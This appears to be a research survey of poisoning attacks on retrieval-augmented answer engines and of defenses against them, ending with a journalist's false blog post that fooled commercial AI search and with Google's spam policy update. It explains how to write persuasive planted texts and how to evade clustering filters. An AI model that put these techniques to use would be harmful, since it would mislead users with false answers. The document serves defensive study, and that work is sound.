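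The damage was also confined to the chosen questions. When the researchers asked 1,000 other questions, black-box texts entered the top five for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. At five texts per question, changing the answers to 1,000 unrelated questions would take about 5,000 texts.

### Fewer planted texts and more honest ones

If the attack's success depends on the planted texts' share of the top-k, it should fall as honest texts take up more of the top-k. Zou and colleagues tested this by setting how many of the five texts PaLM 2 received were planted. The table shows the black-box results.

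| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single planted text among four others still produced the false answer about half the time. These figures assume the text has already reached the model. If the retriever found a lone planted text in Natural Questions as reliably as it found the five, overall success would be about 0.96 × 0.48 = 46%. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) later ran the full search with one PoisonedRAG text per question. Across eight newer models, success averaged 51% on Natural Questions, 56% on HotpotQA and 39% on MS-MARCO, close to the first row of the table.

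The other way to dilute planted texts is to retrieve more documents. Planted texts can fill every place as long as *k* is no larger than their number, but any additional places go to legitimate texts. With *k* = 50, the five planted texts made up 10% of the retrieved texts, and black-box success on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. Success rose again when the researchers planted more texts.

Five texts were thus enough partly because the system retrieved only five. ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages in the replay by Chen and Koudas, so five planted pages would make up 19% of them and one would make up 4%.

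### How one text can outweigh several

When one planted text appears in the top five, often fewer than four of the other passages contradict it. The benchmarks label about 1.2 passages per question as relevant in Natural Questions and 2 in HotpotQA. The rest of the top five are probably passages on the same subject that don't contain the answer, so only one or two may contradict the planted text.

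Several research groups have since tried to win that contest with a single document. AuthChain, which Chang and colleagues published in 2025, supports the false answer with invented evidence and the names of experts or institutions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which also uses one text per question and presents the correct answer as outdated. In DenialRAG, the planted text states the correct answer and gives a reason to reject it.

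All three methods address the same weakness of a plain false claim, which is that it may conflict with an honest text retrieved alongside it or with the right answer the model learned in training. A text that also explains the disagreement makes the model more likely to give the false answer. Zhurekbay and colleagues measured this effect by removing the denial from their texts and leaving only the false assertion. Average success on four models fell by 17 percentage points overall, and from 79.0% to 58.5% on Natural Questions.

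They compared the methods on 100 questions from each benchmark, keeping only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. Each attack planted one text per question, and the DenialRAG texts were at most 100 words long. The table shows success rates for four of the eight models, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Method, one text per question | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
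|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (plain claim) | 67% | 34% | 54% | 41% |
| AuthChain (invented authority) | 85% | 52% | 63% | 38% |
| CorruptRAG (claimed update) | 77% | 46% | 84% | 79% |
| DenialRAG (explicit denial) | 90% | 52% | 69% | 40% |

All four methods worked better on GPT-5.2 than on the older GPT-4o, so newer models weren't always harder to fool. On GPT-5.5, the denials and invented authorities worked no better than a plain claim, but the claimed updates worked on 69% to 91% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

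Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that stronger models can check a denial against what they learned in training, but can't check whether an unfamiliar update is real. This is plausible, and it would make the weakness hard to remove, because a model that rejected every surprising update would lose much of the benefit of retrieval. But the study didn't isolate this explanation, and the methods differ in more than the type of claim.

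The rule about shares does not hold for every kind of planted text. Zhurekbay and colleagues gave two small models one DenialRAG text and between 0 and 19 honest passages. As the planted share fell from 100% to 5%, the attack's success rate went from 87% to 93% on Mistral-7B and from 86% to 83% on LLaMA-3.1-8B. Adding honest passages hardly helped, perhaps because few of them addressed the question directly. An attacker needs a large share of the top-k for plain claims, but a text that explains away its contradiction with the honest passages can succeed with a small share. The test guaranteed the planted text a place among the passages, so it did not measure how often a search would retrieve that text.

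### ToxicRAG and the size of the store

In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) combined a claimed update with invented authorities in one longer story. They asked for texts of up to 220 words and planted one for each of 100 questions per benchmark. Against four small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the attack succeeded 86% to 91% of the time on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS-MARCO.

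The stores in this experiment were tiny. For Natural Questions, the researchers indexed all 100 planted texts but only 115 to 127 genuine passages, those labeled as relevant to the chosen questions, so planted texts made up about 45% of the store. They made up a third of the HotpotQA store and 1% of the MS-MARCO store, which had 9,139 genuine passages.

In the Natural Questions test, planted texts took 47% of the top-five places, an average of 2.35 per question. At most one of those could have been written for that question, so on average more than one of the five places held a planted text about something else. A full store would probably have filled such places with genuine passages closer to the subject. Lu and colleagues say that these results don't describe searches of the complete benchmarks. They also tested HotpotQA stores of up to 100,000 genuine passages, about a fiftieth of the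 full set.

On MS-MARCO, ToxicRAG's longer story was harder to retrieve than a single PoisonedRAG text but much more persuasive once retrieved. At least one planted text reached the model for 66% of questions with ToxicRAG and 88% with PoisonedRAG, but overall success was about 62% for ToxicRAG and 34% to 43% for PoisonedRAG. Dividing overall success by the retrieval rate gives an estimated adoption rate of more than 90% for ToxicRAG and between 39% and 49% for PoisonedRAG. This estimate is rough because the retrieval rates count any planted text, including those for other questions.

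Results from different laboratories are also hard to compare. With the same model (LLaMA-3.1-8B), the same benchmark (Natural Questions) and one PoisonedRAG text per question, Zhurekbay and colleagues measured 56% success and Lu and colleagues 30%. The two groups used different retrievers, questions and tests of success. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted any response containing the false answer as a success, while Lu and colleagues had a language model judge whether the response adopted it. The first method especially favors DenialRAG, whose texts mention both the correct and the false answer.

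### More texts can be easier to detect

Planting more texts raises the attacker's share of the top-k, but it can also reveal the attack. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on HotpotQA with LLaMA-3.1-8B and TrustRAG, a filter that detects tight clusters of similar texts and texts that contradict what the model already knows. One CorruptRAG text per question got past the filter and changed the answer in 30.0% of cases, while ten per question did so in only 8.3%.

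The ten texts followed one template and repeated the same question, so their embeddings formed the kind of cluster that the filter removes. A single text has no near-copies to cluster with.

Jung and colleagues designed CamoDocs to avoid this problem. Its texts mix false claims with honest material and leave out the exact question, and their wording varies so that the embeddings spread apart. With ten texts per question, CamoDocs succeeded in 29.1% of cases against the same filter, compared with 8.2% for ten PoisonedRAG texts. On HotpotQA, its average success rate across seven defenses was 61.8% with GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

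The disguise makes the texts harder to retrieve, because they no longer contain the exact question. On MS-MARCO with LLaMA-3.1-8B, average success across the seven defenses was 25%. Putting the question back raised it to 47%, but a simple check for documents that repeat the user's question then cut it to 12%. The texts also read badly, because the method replaces ordinary words with others that don't fit. A readability filter helped, but the published sample is still close to nonsense. A moderator or a curious reader would notice such a text on a public page, though perhaps not in a database that people rarely read.

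Similarity among the planted texts seems to matter more than their number. In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote five texts per question in different styles and limited how much wording the texts could share. A filter of the same kind kept 90.5% of the retrieved planted texts. Without those limits, it kept 42.9%, and the attack's success rate against two such defenses fell from 43.6% to 26.5%. With no defense, the success rate was 93% to 95% either way, so repeated wording did not hurt the attack there.

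Chen and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG with one to five false texts per HotpotQA question and averaged the results over nine systems, eight of which had defenses. The attack's average success rate fell when they went from one text to two, then rose as they added more, up to five.

### How realistic the laboratory is

All these experiments assume that the attacker knows the question. The black-box texts in PoisonedRAG contain it word for word, but an attacker can't match every wording of a question that users phrase in hundreds of ways. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each question after the texts were planted, and success with PaLM 2 fell from 97% to 87%, 99% to 93% and 91% to 79% on the three datasets. Rephrasing can weaken an attack more when it relies on a single text. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that it lowered DenialRAG's success on MS-MARCO from 67% to 48% with GPT-5-mini.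 These rewordings kept the meaning of the whole question, so they are a milder test than the way a live answer engine rewrites queries.

The experiments also let the attacker write to the document store, as a company insider could. Zou and colleagues argue that Wikipedia is exposed too and cite an estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents. But their experiment added texts directly to a saved copy, where no editor could remove them. The retrievers in these studies compare only the text, so an anonymous page and an official one would score the same if their wording were equally similar to the question.

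The choice of retriever affects the result, even among retrievers of this type. Chen and colleagues kept their planted texts fixed and replaced Contriever with DPR. The share of planted texts that reached the top five fell from 85.9% to 42.6%, and the attack's success rate without a defense fell from 85.5% to 61.8%. With a third retriever, ANCE, the success rate was 84.5%. Most of the other experiments used Contriever, so their headline figures may be too high for some systems.

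Most of the systems Zou and colleagues tested searched once and then answered, but one was an agent that could search several times and reason between searches. Black-box attacks on the agent succeeded 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on the three benchmarks, compared with 91% to 99% for single searches with PaLM 2. Repeated searching gives an engine more chances to find both honest evidence and planted pages. In this test the overall effect favored the honest evidence, although five planted texts still changed more than half the answers.

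The questions had short answers that a program could check, such as a date or a composer's name. Zou and colleagues list biased product recommendations among the dangers, but they left open-ended questions out of their main tests. They did test 100 claims that the model had to mark as supported, refuted or undecided, and the black-box attack succeeded 97% of the time. A request for a recommendation, however, may have several reasonable answers, and a planted text may move a product from fourth place to second without changing the rest of the answer. A success rate for factual answers can't measure that kind of influence.

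Zou and colleagues told their models to answer from the retrieved texts, keep the answer short and say so if the texts didn't contain one. A model that follows these instructions has little room to compare sources or report that they disagree. High success under these conditions also partly reflects the use of instructions designed for a reliable store.

The original models are now old, but the basic result doesn't depend on them. Chen and colleagues repeated the black-box attack on the full Natural Questions and HotpotQA stores with newer versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They used a stricter test, in which the response had to contain the false answer and not the true one. When the system had no defense, five PoisonedRAG texts succeeded for 86% to 92% of the questions. But these models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none of the five-text tests without a defense used a recent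 commercial model. The newest model in the single-text tests, GPT-5.5, is older than GPT-6, which Kong and colleagues used in their ranking experiment.

Some laboratory conditions work against the attacker. Benchmark questions concern known facts, so the document store usually contains an honest answer, and the model may also have learned it in training. Jung and colleagues found that LLaMA-3.1-8B could answer 37% of their HotpotQA questions without any documents. For a narrow query, the store may contain no honest answer and the model may not have learned one, so a single false page might succeed more often than a single false text did against Wikipedia.

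An experiment on a ready-made store can't show whether an outsider can get that page retrieved. That requires a test on the live web, such as the one in which researchers at Fudan University published posts and then questioned ten answer engines.

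## RobustRAG and other defenses against false retrieved texts

In most PoisonedRAG experiments, the model read all the retrieved texts together, so one false passage could affect how it used the others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. For some questions, they could prove that no false passage would change a correct answer, however the attacker wrote it. The proof requires honest passages to outnumber false ones, as do several later defenses.

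### How RobustRAG works

The main tests used the top ten passages. The model receives the question with one passage at a time and answers it, or replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. A planted passage can therefore corrupt only the answer generated from it.

Combining the answers is harder because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". RobustRAG has two ways to combine them.

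The first uses keywords. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within an answer doesn't raise its count. The software keeps the words whose count reaches a threshold

μ = min(*α* × *n*, *β*)

Here *n* is the number of passages that produced an answer. For short factual questions, the researchers set *α* = 0.2 and *β* = 3. If all ten passages produce an answer, the threshold is 2, so a keyword that only one planted passage supports is removed. The model then answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages.

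The second way uses token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. RobustRAG computes these probabilities separately for each passage, adds up each token's probabilities across the passages and chooses the token with the highest total. A planted passage can add at most 1 to any total. If the other passages put one token ahead by more than the number of planted passages, the attacker can't change the choice. In longer texts, when the two highest totals are close, RobustRAG uses the token the model would have written without any passages.

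### What the certificate guarantees

The proof is easiest to follow for a multiple-choice question, where each passage casts one vote. The answer is certified against *k*′ planted passages if

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > *k*′

with only the honest passages counted. Suppose one of ten passages is false. Of the nine honest ones, six support the correct answer, one supports a wrong answer and two don't help. The lead is 5, which is more than 1, so the answer is certified. The planted passage can raise the wrong answer to two votes, and the correct one still wins 6 to 2.

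If six of the ten passages are false, the correct answer loses the vote 6 to 4 even when all four genuine passages support it. An attacker may need far fewer than six, because passages that don't answer the question aren't counted. Three planted passages outnumber two genuine ones if the other five are irrelevant.

Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each question-answering benchmark, using passages from Google Search and allowing one planted passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of news questions, Mistral-7B with the keyword method answered 71% correctly when there was no attack. Its certified accuracy was 38%, which is the share of questions for which the researchers could prove that no single planted passage would make the answer wrong, even if the attacker knew the question, the model and the defense. The other correct answers may also have been safe, but the researchers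 couldn't prove it. Across two short-answer benchmarks and two models, certified accuracy ranged from 26% to 38%. On multiple-choice questions it was 69% to 71%.

Against an actual PoisonedRAG text, the keyword method did better than its guarantee, cutting the attack's success rate on RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B from 80% to 15%.

RobustRAG lost little accuracy on clean questions with short answers. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, ordinary RAG scored 69%, the keyword method slightly more, and the token method 62%. On biographies, the keyword method lowered the score more, from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100, because a list of keywords leaves out much of the detail. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG, rather than ten times as long, because each call to the model contained only one passage.

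Certified accuracy fell as the researchers allowed more planted passages, reaching zero at five out of ten. Computing a certificate requires the correct answer and a set of passages known not to be planted. Certification is therefore a way to test a system in advance, but an answer engine couldn't use it to mark a live answer as safe.

### Two relevant pages, one of them planted

On a narrow query, only two of the ten retrieved passages may be relevant, one honest and one planted. The model answers "I don't know" for the other eight, so the vote is tied at 1 to 1. Without the planted passage, the honest answer would lead by one vote. A certificate requires that lead to be greater than the number of planted passages, which is also one, so there is no certificate.

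The keyword filter doesn't help either. When two passages produce an answer (*n* = 2), the threshold is 0.4, so the true and false keywords both pass and the model has to choose between them without seeing either page. With these settings, a keyword from a single passage passes whenever five or fewer passages produce an answer. Retrieving more pages makes no difference if none of the additional pages is relevant.

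Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit: when useful honest passages don't outnumber malicious ones, even a person couldn't reliably find the right answer from the passages alone. It is reasonable to assume an honest majority for questions about a famous mountain, but that assumption often fails for a small company or a new product.

Isolation can also fail on ordinary benchmark questions. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) tested a simpler form of it, in which the system groups similar answers and takes the most common one. Qian planted one fluent false text per question in a store of 361,000 passages from Natural Questions, and used Llama-2-7B to generate the answers. The attacker could write to the store and knew the retriever's parameters.

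| Defense | Attack success rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 1× |
| Reranker | 46.8% | +120 milliseconds |
| Keyword and meaning search, with reranker | 41.5% | +120 milliseconds |
| Separate answers and a vote, 5 passages | 38.2% | 5× |
| Separate answers and a vote, 10 passages | 31.4% | 10× |
| All of these, 5 passages | 25.6% | 6× |
| All of these, 10 passages | 21.3% | 11× |

The attack still worked on 38.2% of the questions, even though the four other passages should have outvoted the planted one. This is probably because few of those four contained an answer.

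The search changes and the reranker act during retrieval. Together they reduced the share of questions with planted text in the top ten from 84.6% to 67.3%. Combining them with the vote worked better than using either alone, but a sixfold delay is a lot for a search product.

Qian also rewrote the planted texts to score well with the same reranker that the defender used. The attack's success rate rose from 46.8% to 51.2% against the reranker, and from 41.5% to 44.1% against the reranker with mixed search. Preparing each text took 42 to 51 minutes instead of 15. Qian didn't adapt the attack to the vote, so the 25.6% may understate how often an attacker who knows about the vote would succeed.

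### Clustering and conflict checks

*TrustRAG* (2025) introduced the filter that CamoDocs was designed to evade. The filter first removes texts whose embeddings are unusually tightly grouped. The model then sets aside any remaining texts that conflict with what it learned in training.

Clustering works poorly against a single planted text, which has no near-copies. Without the conflict check, clustering left the attack's success rate at 47% to 50% on three benchmarks when a fifth of the retrieved texts were false, but at only 2% to 19% when the share was higher. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, found the same pattern with RAGDefender, another similarity-based filter. On HotpotQA, with five retrieved texts, RAGDefender did not reduce the success rate of one planted text (70%, compared with 68% without the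 filter), but it cut the success rate of two from 77% to 32%.

The conflict check has a different weakness, because it relies on what the model already knows. Jung and colleagues tested this on NeoQA, a benchmark about fictional events that no model could have learned. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. The model scored 3.3% with no documents, so the filter had removed nearly all the benefit of retrieval. Changing the clustering threshold never brought accuracy above 12.6%. On HotpotQA, whose facts the model partly knew, accuracy fell only from 49.1% to 43.7%.

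This makes TrustRAG a poor choice for narrow queries. If a model's training data didn't cover a product, the model can't distinguish an accurate page about it from a false one, and if the filter removes both, the user gets no answer.

*SeCon-RAG* (2025) aims to discard fewer legitimate documents. Its first stage removes a text only if a clustering filter and a separate check of the text's meaning both flag it. The drawback is that a planted text has to get past only one of the two checks.

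### Weighting pages by reliability

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the search engine's ranking as evidence. It assumes that planting a page at the top of the results is harder for an attacker than planting one near the bottom, because search companies have spent decades fighting spam.

Like RobustRAG, their system first gets a separate answer from each page. A second model compares every pair of answers and marks any contradictions. The system then looks for the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other and gives that group to the language model. If two groups are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked pages.

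The researchers proved that the chance of selecting a planted page approaches zero as the number of retrieved pages grows, if at most a fifth of them are planted and the second model rarely misjudges a contradiction. If the second model never made mistakes, the system would tolerate any share of planted pages below half.

With GPT-4o-mini and ten pages per question, accuracy on Natural Questions without an attack was 66.0% with the defense and 66.6% with ordinary RAG. A prompt injection in the top-ranked page lowered accuracy to 59.6% with the defense and 31.2% with ordinary RAG. When the injection was in the lowest-ranked page, accuracy was 65.4% with the defense and 41.0% with ordinary RAG. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false facts. The model's score on biographies did not drop, as it did with RobustRAG, because the model could still read the selected pages. The defense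 requires eleven calls to the language model instead of one, plus 45 comparisons between answers.

For larger searches, the system draws 20 random samples of two pages each and looks for agreement among the resulting answers. Each page is 10% less likely to be selected than the page above it. With 50 pages, a planted page at the top would appear in about four of the 20 samples on average, and one at the bottom would appear in almost none. This weighting therefore protects against a poorly ranked planted page but gives extra influence to one that reaches the top.

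When the narrow query returns one honest page and one planted page, the two contradict each other, so each forms a group of one and the system chooses the higher-ranked page. This helps only if the search engine ranks the honest page higher, and an attacker who writes a page for that exact query may well outrank an honest page that mentions the subject in passing.

There is some evidence that ReliabilityRAG also helps with ordinary disagreements between web pages. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested 100 questions for which Google had returned conflicting pages, with no false pages planted for the experiment. On this small sample, ReliabilityRAG answered 56% correctly, compared with 48% for ordinary RAG and 50% for TrustRAG's clustering stage.

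### When planted texts fill the top-k

In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen and colleagues tested these defenses by planting five texts per question and retrieving only five, which leaves little room for genuine evidence. The table shows average success rates for three small models on 100 HotpotQA questions. In both attacks, the attacker could write to the store but didn't know the retriever's parameters.

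| Defense | PoisonedRAG texts | Texts written in different styles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 91% |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 68% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 93% | 92% |
| TrustRAG | 2% | 29% |
| SeCon-RAG | 2% | 26% |

ReliabilityRAG gave no protection because the planted texts agreed with each other and formed the largest consistent group. The test was far outside the conditions covered by its guarantee or by RobustRAG's. TrustRAG did much better because it treats close agreement as suspicious.

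The second column shows how much TrustRAG's success depended on attackers using repetitive texts. Chen and colleagues designed their texts with clustering filters in mind, but didn't adjust them based on a filter's responses. When they also used the retriever's parameters, the attack success rate rose to 36% against TrustRAG and 38% against SeCon-RAG. An attacker who could test texts against the filter might succeed more often.

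### Restricting attention between documents

Through attention, a language model computes its representation of each token using the tokens before it. When several retrieved documents share one input, a false document can therefore affect the model's representation of an accurate document that comes after it. SDAG, a method by Dekel and colleagues, prevents this by blocking attention between retrieved documents, while still letting the question and the answer draw on all of them.

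With one planted text among five and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SDAG lowered the attack's success rate from 68% to 41% on HotpotQA and from 41% to 17% on Natural Questions. Correct answers on HotpotQA rose only from 15% to 23%, so other wrong answers replaced many of the attacker's. With two planted texts, SDAG alone lowered the attack's success rate on HotpotQA only from 77% to 63%. Adding RAGDefender lowered it to 28%.

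SDAG needs no extra calls to the model. It reduced accuracy on clean questions, but brief additional training recovered the loss. The operator must be able to change the model's attention, so SDAG cannot be used with models available only through a company's API.

Dekel and colleagues also tested SDAG against two adaptive attackers. One could read the honest documents before writing, and the other revised the planted text after seeing SDAG's answer. SDAG did better than ordinary attention against both. Planted texts were most effective when their embeddings were close to those of the honest documents, so an attacker has a reason to imitate the pages already in the results.

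### Tracing an answer to its tokens

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, built a detector called TRACE. It measures how strongly each token in a document affects the model's readiness to give an answer:

influence(*xᵢ*) = ‖∇ log P(*y* | *x*)‖

The gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the embedding of token *xᵢ*, and *y* is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". A large value means that a small change to the embedding would greatly change the probability of that phrase. TRACE finds the most influential words in each retrieved document and keeps those that recur in several documents. It then repeats the measurement with each of these words in place of the phrase, and raises an alarm if influential words again recur.

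With five PoisonedRAG texts per question and balanced settings, TRACE detected 88% of attacks on average and identified the attacker's chosen answer in 81% of cases. It raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. If 10 of 10,000 questions were under attack, TRACE would catch about 9 of them and raise about 1,300 false alarms, so it is more useful for choosing what to inspect than for blocking answers automatically. A check took 1.0 to 1.3 seconds on two of the models and about 9 seconds on a third.

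TRACE raises false alarms more often when honest pages agree. On 17 clean questions with at least three passages supporting the correct answer, its false-alarm rate was 39%. Chen, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE can't distinguish honest agreement from malicious agreement. It also depends on repetition, so an attacker who knew about it could try to evade it by planting a single text or varying the wording of the false claim. The main tests used PoisonedRAG texts, which aren't designed to evade TRACE.

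### Which systems can use these defenses

The operator of a closed document store has the most options. A company that runs its own open-weight model can restrict attention, trace influential tokens and use a reranker. It can also record who added each document, which is better evidence of reliability than text similarity. Voting is less suitable for many company questions because the answer, such as the correct travel allowance, may appear in only one official document. The company would do better to give that document priority over any number of other texts.

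On the open web, weighting by rank has the strongest case, since an outsider has to compete for a high position. It works best on subjects that many independent sites cover. Clustering is riskier on the open web because honest news sites often republish the same agency report and may look coordinated. Counting pages can lead to the opposite error, since one person can publish the same claim on several sites that look independent.

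ReliabilityRAG's basic method requires more computation as the number of sources grows. In the replay by Chen and Koudas, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages on average. With that many pages, the method would need 26 separate answers and 325 comparisons before the model could write the final answer. Sampling would reduce the comparisons, but the 20 samples would still require 20 answers.

Little is known about the defenses inside commercial engines. Jung and colleagues tested two commercial models with ten CamoDocs texts per HotpotQA question. With RobustRAG, the attack succeeded in 61% of cases on GPT-5.4-mini and 56% on Claude Haiku 4.5. With TrustRAG, it succeeded in 24% and 8%. But they supplied the document store, the retriever and the defenses themselves, so these results don't apply to ChatGPT or Claude with web search.

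## A BBC reporter's false blog post and Google's spam rule

In early 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, tested commercial answer engines by publishing one false blog post. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating its claims as fact. In May, Google updated its spam policies to say they also cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine. Google's changelog doesn't link this rule to Germain's test, but the rule covers the kind of manipulation he had publicized.

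### One invented post

Germain was following a tip from Lily Ray, a search consultant, who said that companies were steering AI answers by publishing articles on their own websites. In Pierre-Louis's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes writing a post that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The post put Germain first, based on a South Dakota contest that never took place. Some of the other contestants were invented, and the rest were real reporters who had agreed to appear. Germain published the post on a personal website that gets little traffic.

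The post took 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated its claims within a day, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

The query was extremely narrow. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* pointed out that Google's data on search interest in the subject was a flat line. No other page competed with the post or contradicted it.

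Germain also published a post about traffic officers who were supposedly brilliant with hula hoops. During the interview, Pierre-Louis asked Google about such officers, and the AI Overview named two of the invented ones, with their cities and specialties. By then the BBC had published Germain's story and Google had told Germain it was working on the problem.

The publicity may even have strengthened the hot-dog claim. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take the title by publishing an article that named her the winner of a later contest in Paris. The engine, either Google or ChatGPT (Germain couldn't remember which), still named Germain. Germain's main explanation is that the BBC article and several blog posts had repeated the original claim by then. The BBC article called the claim false, but it also put the same names and words on a far better-known website, where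 a search could find them. This explanation is a guess, because neither reporter could see which pages the engine had retrieved.

Germain found more serious cases already online. AI answers about a medical product drew on a fake study that a company had published, and answers to some financial questions relied on sponsored content. Germain also mentioned an unnamed study in which about 44% of ChatGPT searches for the best product of some kind cited a blog post by a company that ranked itself first. These examples are better evidence of commercial harm than the hot dog example because they involve real competitors and customers. But Germain didn't plant those pages, and nobody knows how the answers would have read without them.

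Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about such manipulation and were trying to stop it. Critics interviewed by Germain thought the companies were doing too little. Germain also thinks the companies could face legal pressure. Section 230, a US law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it may not protect a company whose own model writes the false statement.

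### What was missing from the test

Germain needed only one page and the access any website owner has. The published accounts don't include how many times anyone asked each engine, so there is no success rate to compare with the laboratory figures. Repeated tests matter because an engine's sources change between runs of the same question. Claude's different answer is hard to interpret for the same reason. Claude may have treated the post as unreliable, failed to find it, or answered without searching.

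The demonstration also had no control condition. This hardly weakens the conclusion that the post caused the answers, because no other source could have supplied the winner of a contest that never happened. But it leaves open which conditions the post needed. Germain could have tested this by putting a similar post on a new website, or by making an equally false claim about a subject that hundreds of pages cover. His personal site already existed and belonged to a journalist with a public reputation, which may have helped. Researchers at Fudan University found that forty posts on a new site failed.

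One page can therefore be enough when nothing else answers the question. This case doesn't show how much a single page could influence answers about accounting software, where it would have to compete with other pages. Germain similarly advises readers to trust AI more on Plato's main ideas, which countless sources describe the same way, than on product recommendations or recent news.

### Google's wording of May 15

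Until May 2026, Google defined spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems into ranking content highly. Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* compares that definition with the new one, which adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search." AI Mode is Google's conversational form of search.

Google's *Latest documentation updates* lists the change as a clarification "to make it clear that the spam policies apply to all of Google Search." PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) also describes it as adding no new rules. This is a fair description of how the system works, since a page that Google removed from its search index for spam could never have reached an AI answer. The new wording mainly took away the excuse that a tactic aimed only at the AI answer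 was outside the policy.

A site that breaks Google's spam policies may rank lower or disappear from the results. Automated systems find most violations, but a human reviewer can also impose a penalty, which Google calls a manual action. If a site keeps trying to get around the rules, Google may bar it from features such as Top Stories and remove more of its pages. Since April, Google has also reserved the right to base manual actions on spam reports from the public.

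It is less clear whether the policy would catch a post like Germain's. Most of Google's examples involve techniques such as hidden text and paid links, or large numbers of pages with little value to users. The section on fraud covers false information about a business or service, but Germain's post was about a hot-dog contest. A single, openly published false article fits none of these descriptions well. Google could still act under the general definition, since the post was an attempt to manipulate AI answers. But its software would first have to recognize that the contest was invented, and a filter for mass-produced pages would have little to detect in a single page.

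Google's rule also stops at Google Search. A page that loses its place there may keep its place in ChatGPT, which ranks pages differently.

Penalties also vary by region when planters place an article on a trusted website to benefit from that site's ranking. Google has had a policy against this since 2024. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced that, following discussions with the European Commission, manual actions under the policy would work differently in the European Economic Area from August 30. Google can still penalize the pages elsewhere, but within the area it can only treat them as separate from the host site, so that they rank on their own merits. The policy exempts forums and comment sections, although Google has another rule against spam that users post there.

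### Enforcement since May

Google has released several spam updates since the change. These are revisions to the automated systems that detect spam. The first ran from June 24 to 26 and applied to all languages, according to TechWyse's *Google's June Spam Update Is Complete*. In August, Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, described reports that a recent update had concentrated on mass-produced AI text. Another update began in September and finished in October, as Schwartz (2026) noted in *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report*. Some search consultants also believed that manual actions had become more common, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Is Google Issuing More Google Search Manual Action Penalties?*

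None of this shows how often Google has penalized a site for manipulating an AI answer. A site that mass-produces pages to influence AI Overviews would also break the older rules on search rankings, so outsiders can't tell which violation reduced its traffic. Schwartz (2026) reported in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* that when Google's John Mueller was asked about lists that companies publish to do well in AI search, he said Google's systems would eventually catch up.

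### Companies that rank themselves first

The lists Mueller was asked about are a good test of where optimization becomes manipulation. A software company publishes an article on the best products in its field and ranks its own first, above several competitors. Some companies also agree to include each other in their lists, according to Search Engine Journal. The tactic worked partly because of a data void. Ray argues that few companies used to publish anything so openly biased, so pages with "best" in the title had little competition.

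Ray measured the results in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*. The study covered 100 queries for the best business software of a given type, using Google's AI Overviews collected on April 15, May 15 and June 8, 2026. About 80 of the queries produced an overview. The overviews cited self-promotional lists 323 times, and in 224 of those cases (69%) they didn't recommend the company that had written the list. For help-desk software, for example, Google cited a list in which Pylon ranked itself first, but the overview recommended Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout, three rivals from the same list.

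Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reported a higher figure from Ray in October, with the companies missing from 83% of the AI answers that cited their lists. The first figure counts cited lists, while this one counts answers.

Ray concludes that Google has changed how it treats these lists, and that a small company may be promoting its competitors by publishing one. The first conclusion is plausible, but the 69% figure pools all three dates, and there is no earlier measurement to compare it with. The pattern could also result from how often each name appears. Suppose an overview draws on five lists by five small vendors, each of which puts itself first and then names the same three market leaders. Each leader appears in all five lists and each vendor in only one, so a model that favors names found in several sources will recommend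 the leaders, even if Google has no rule against self-promotion.

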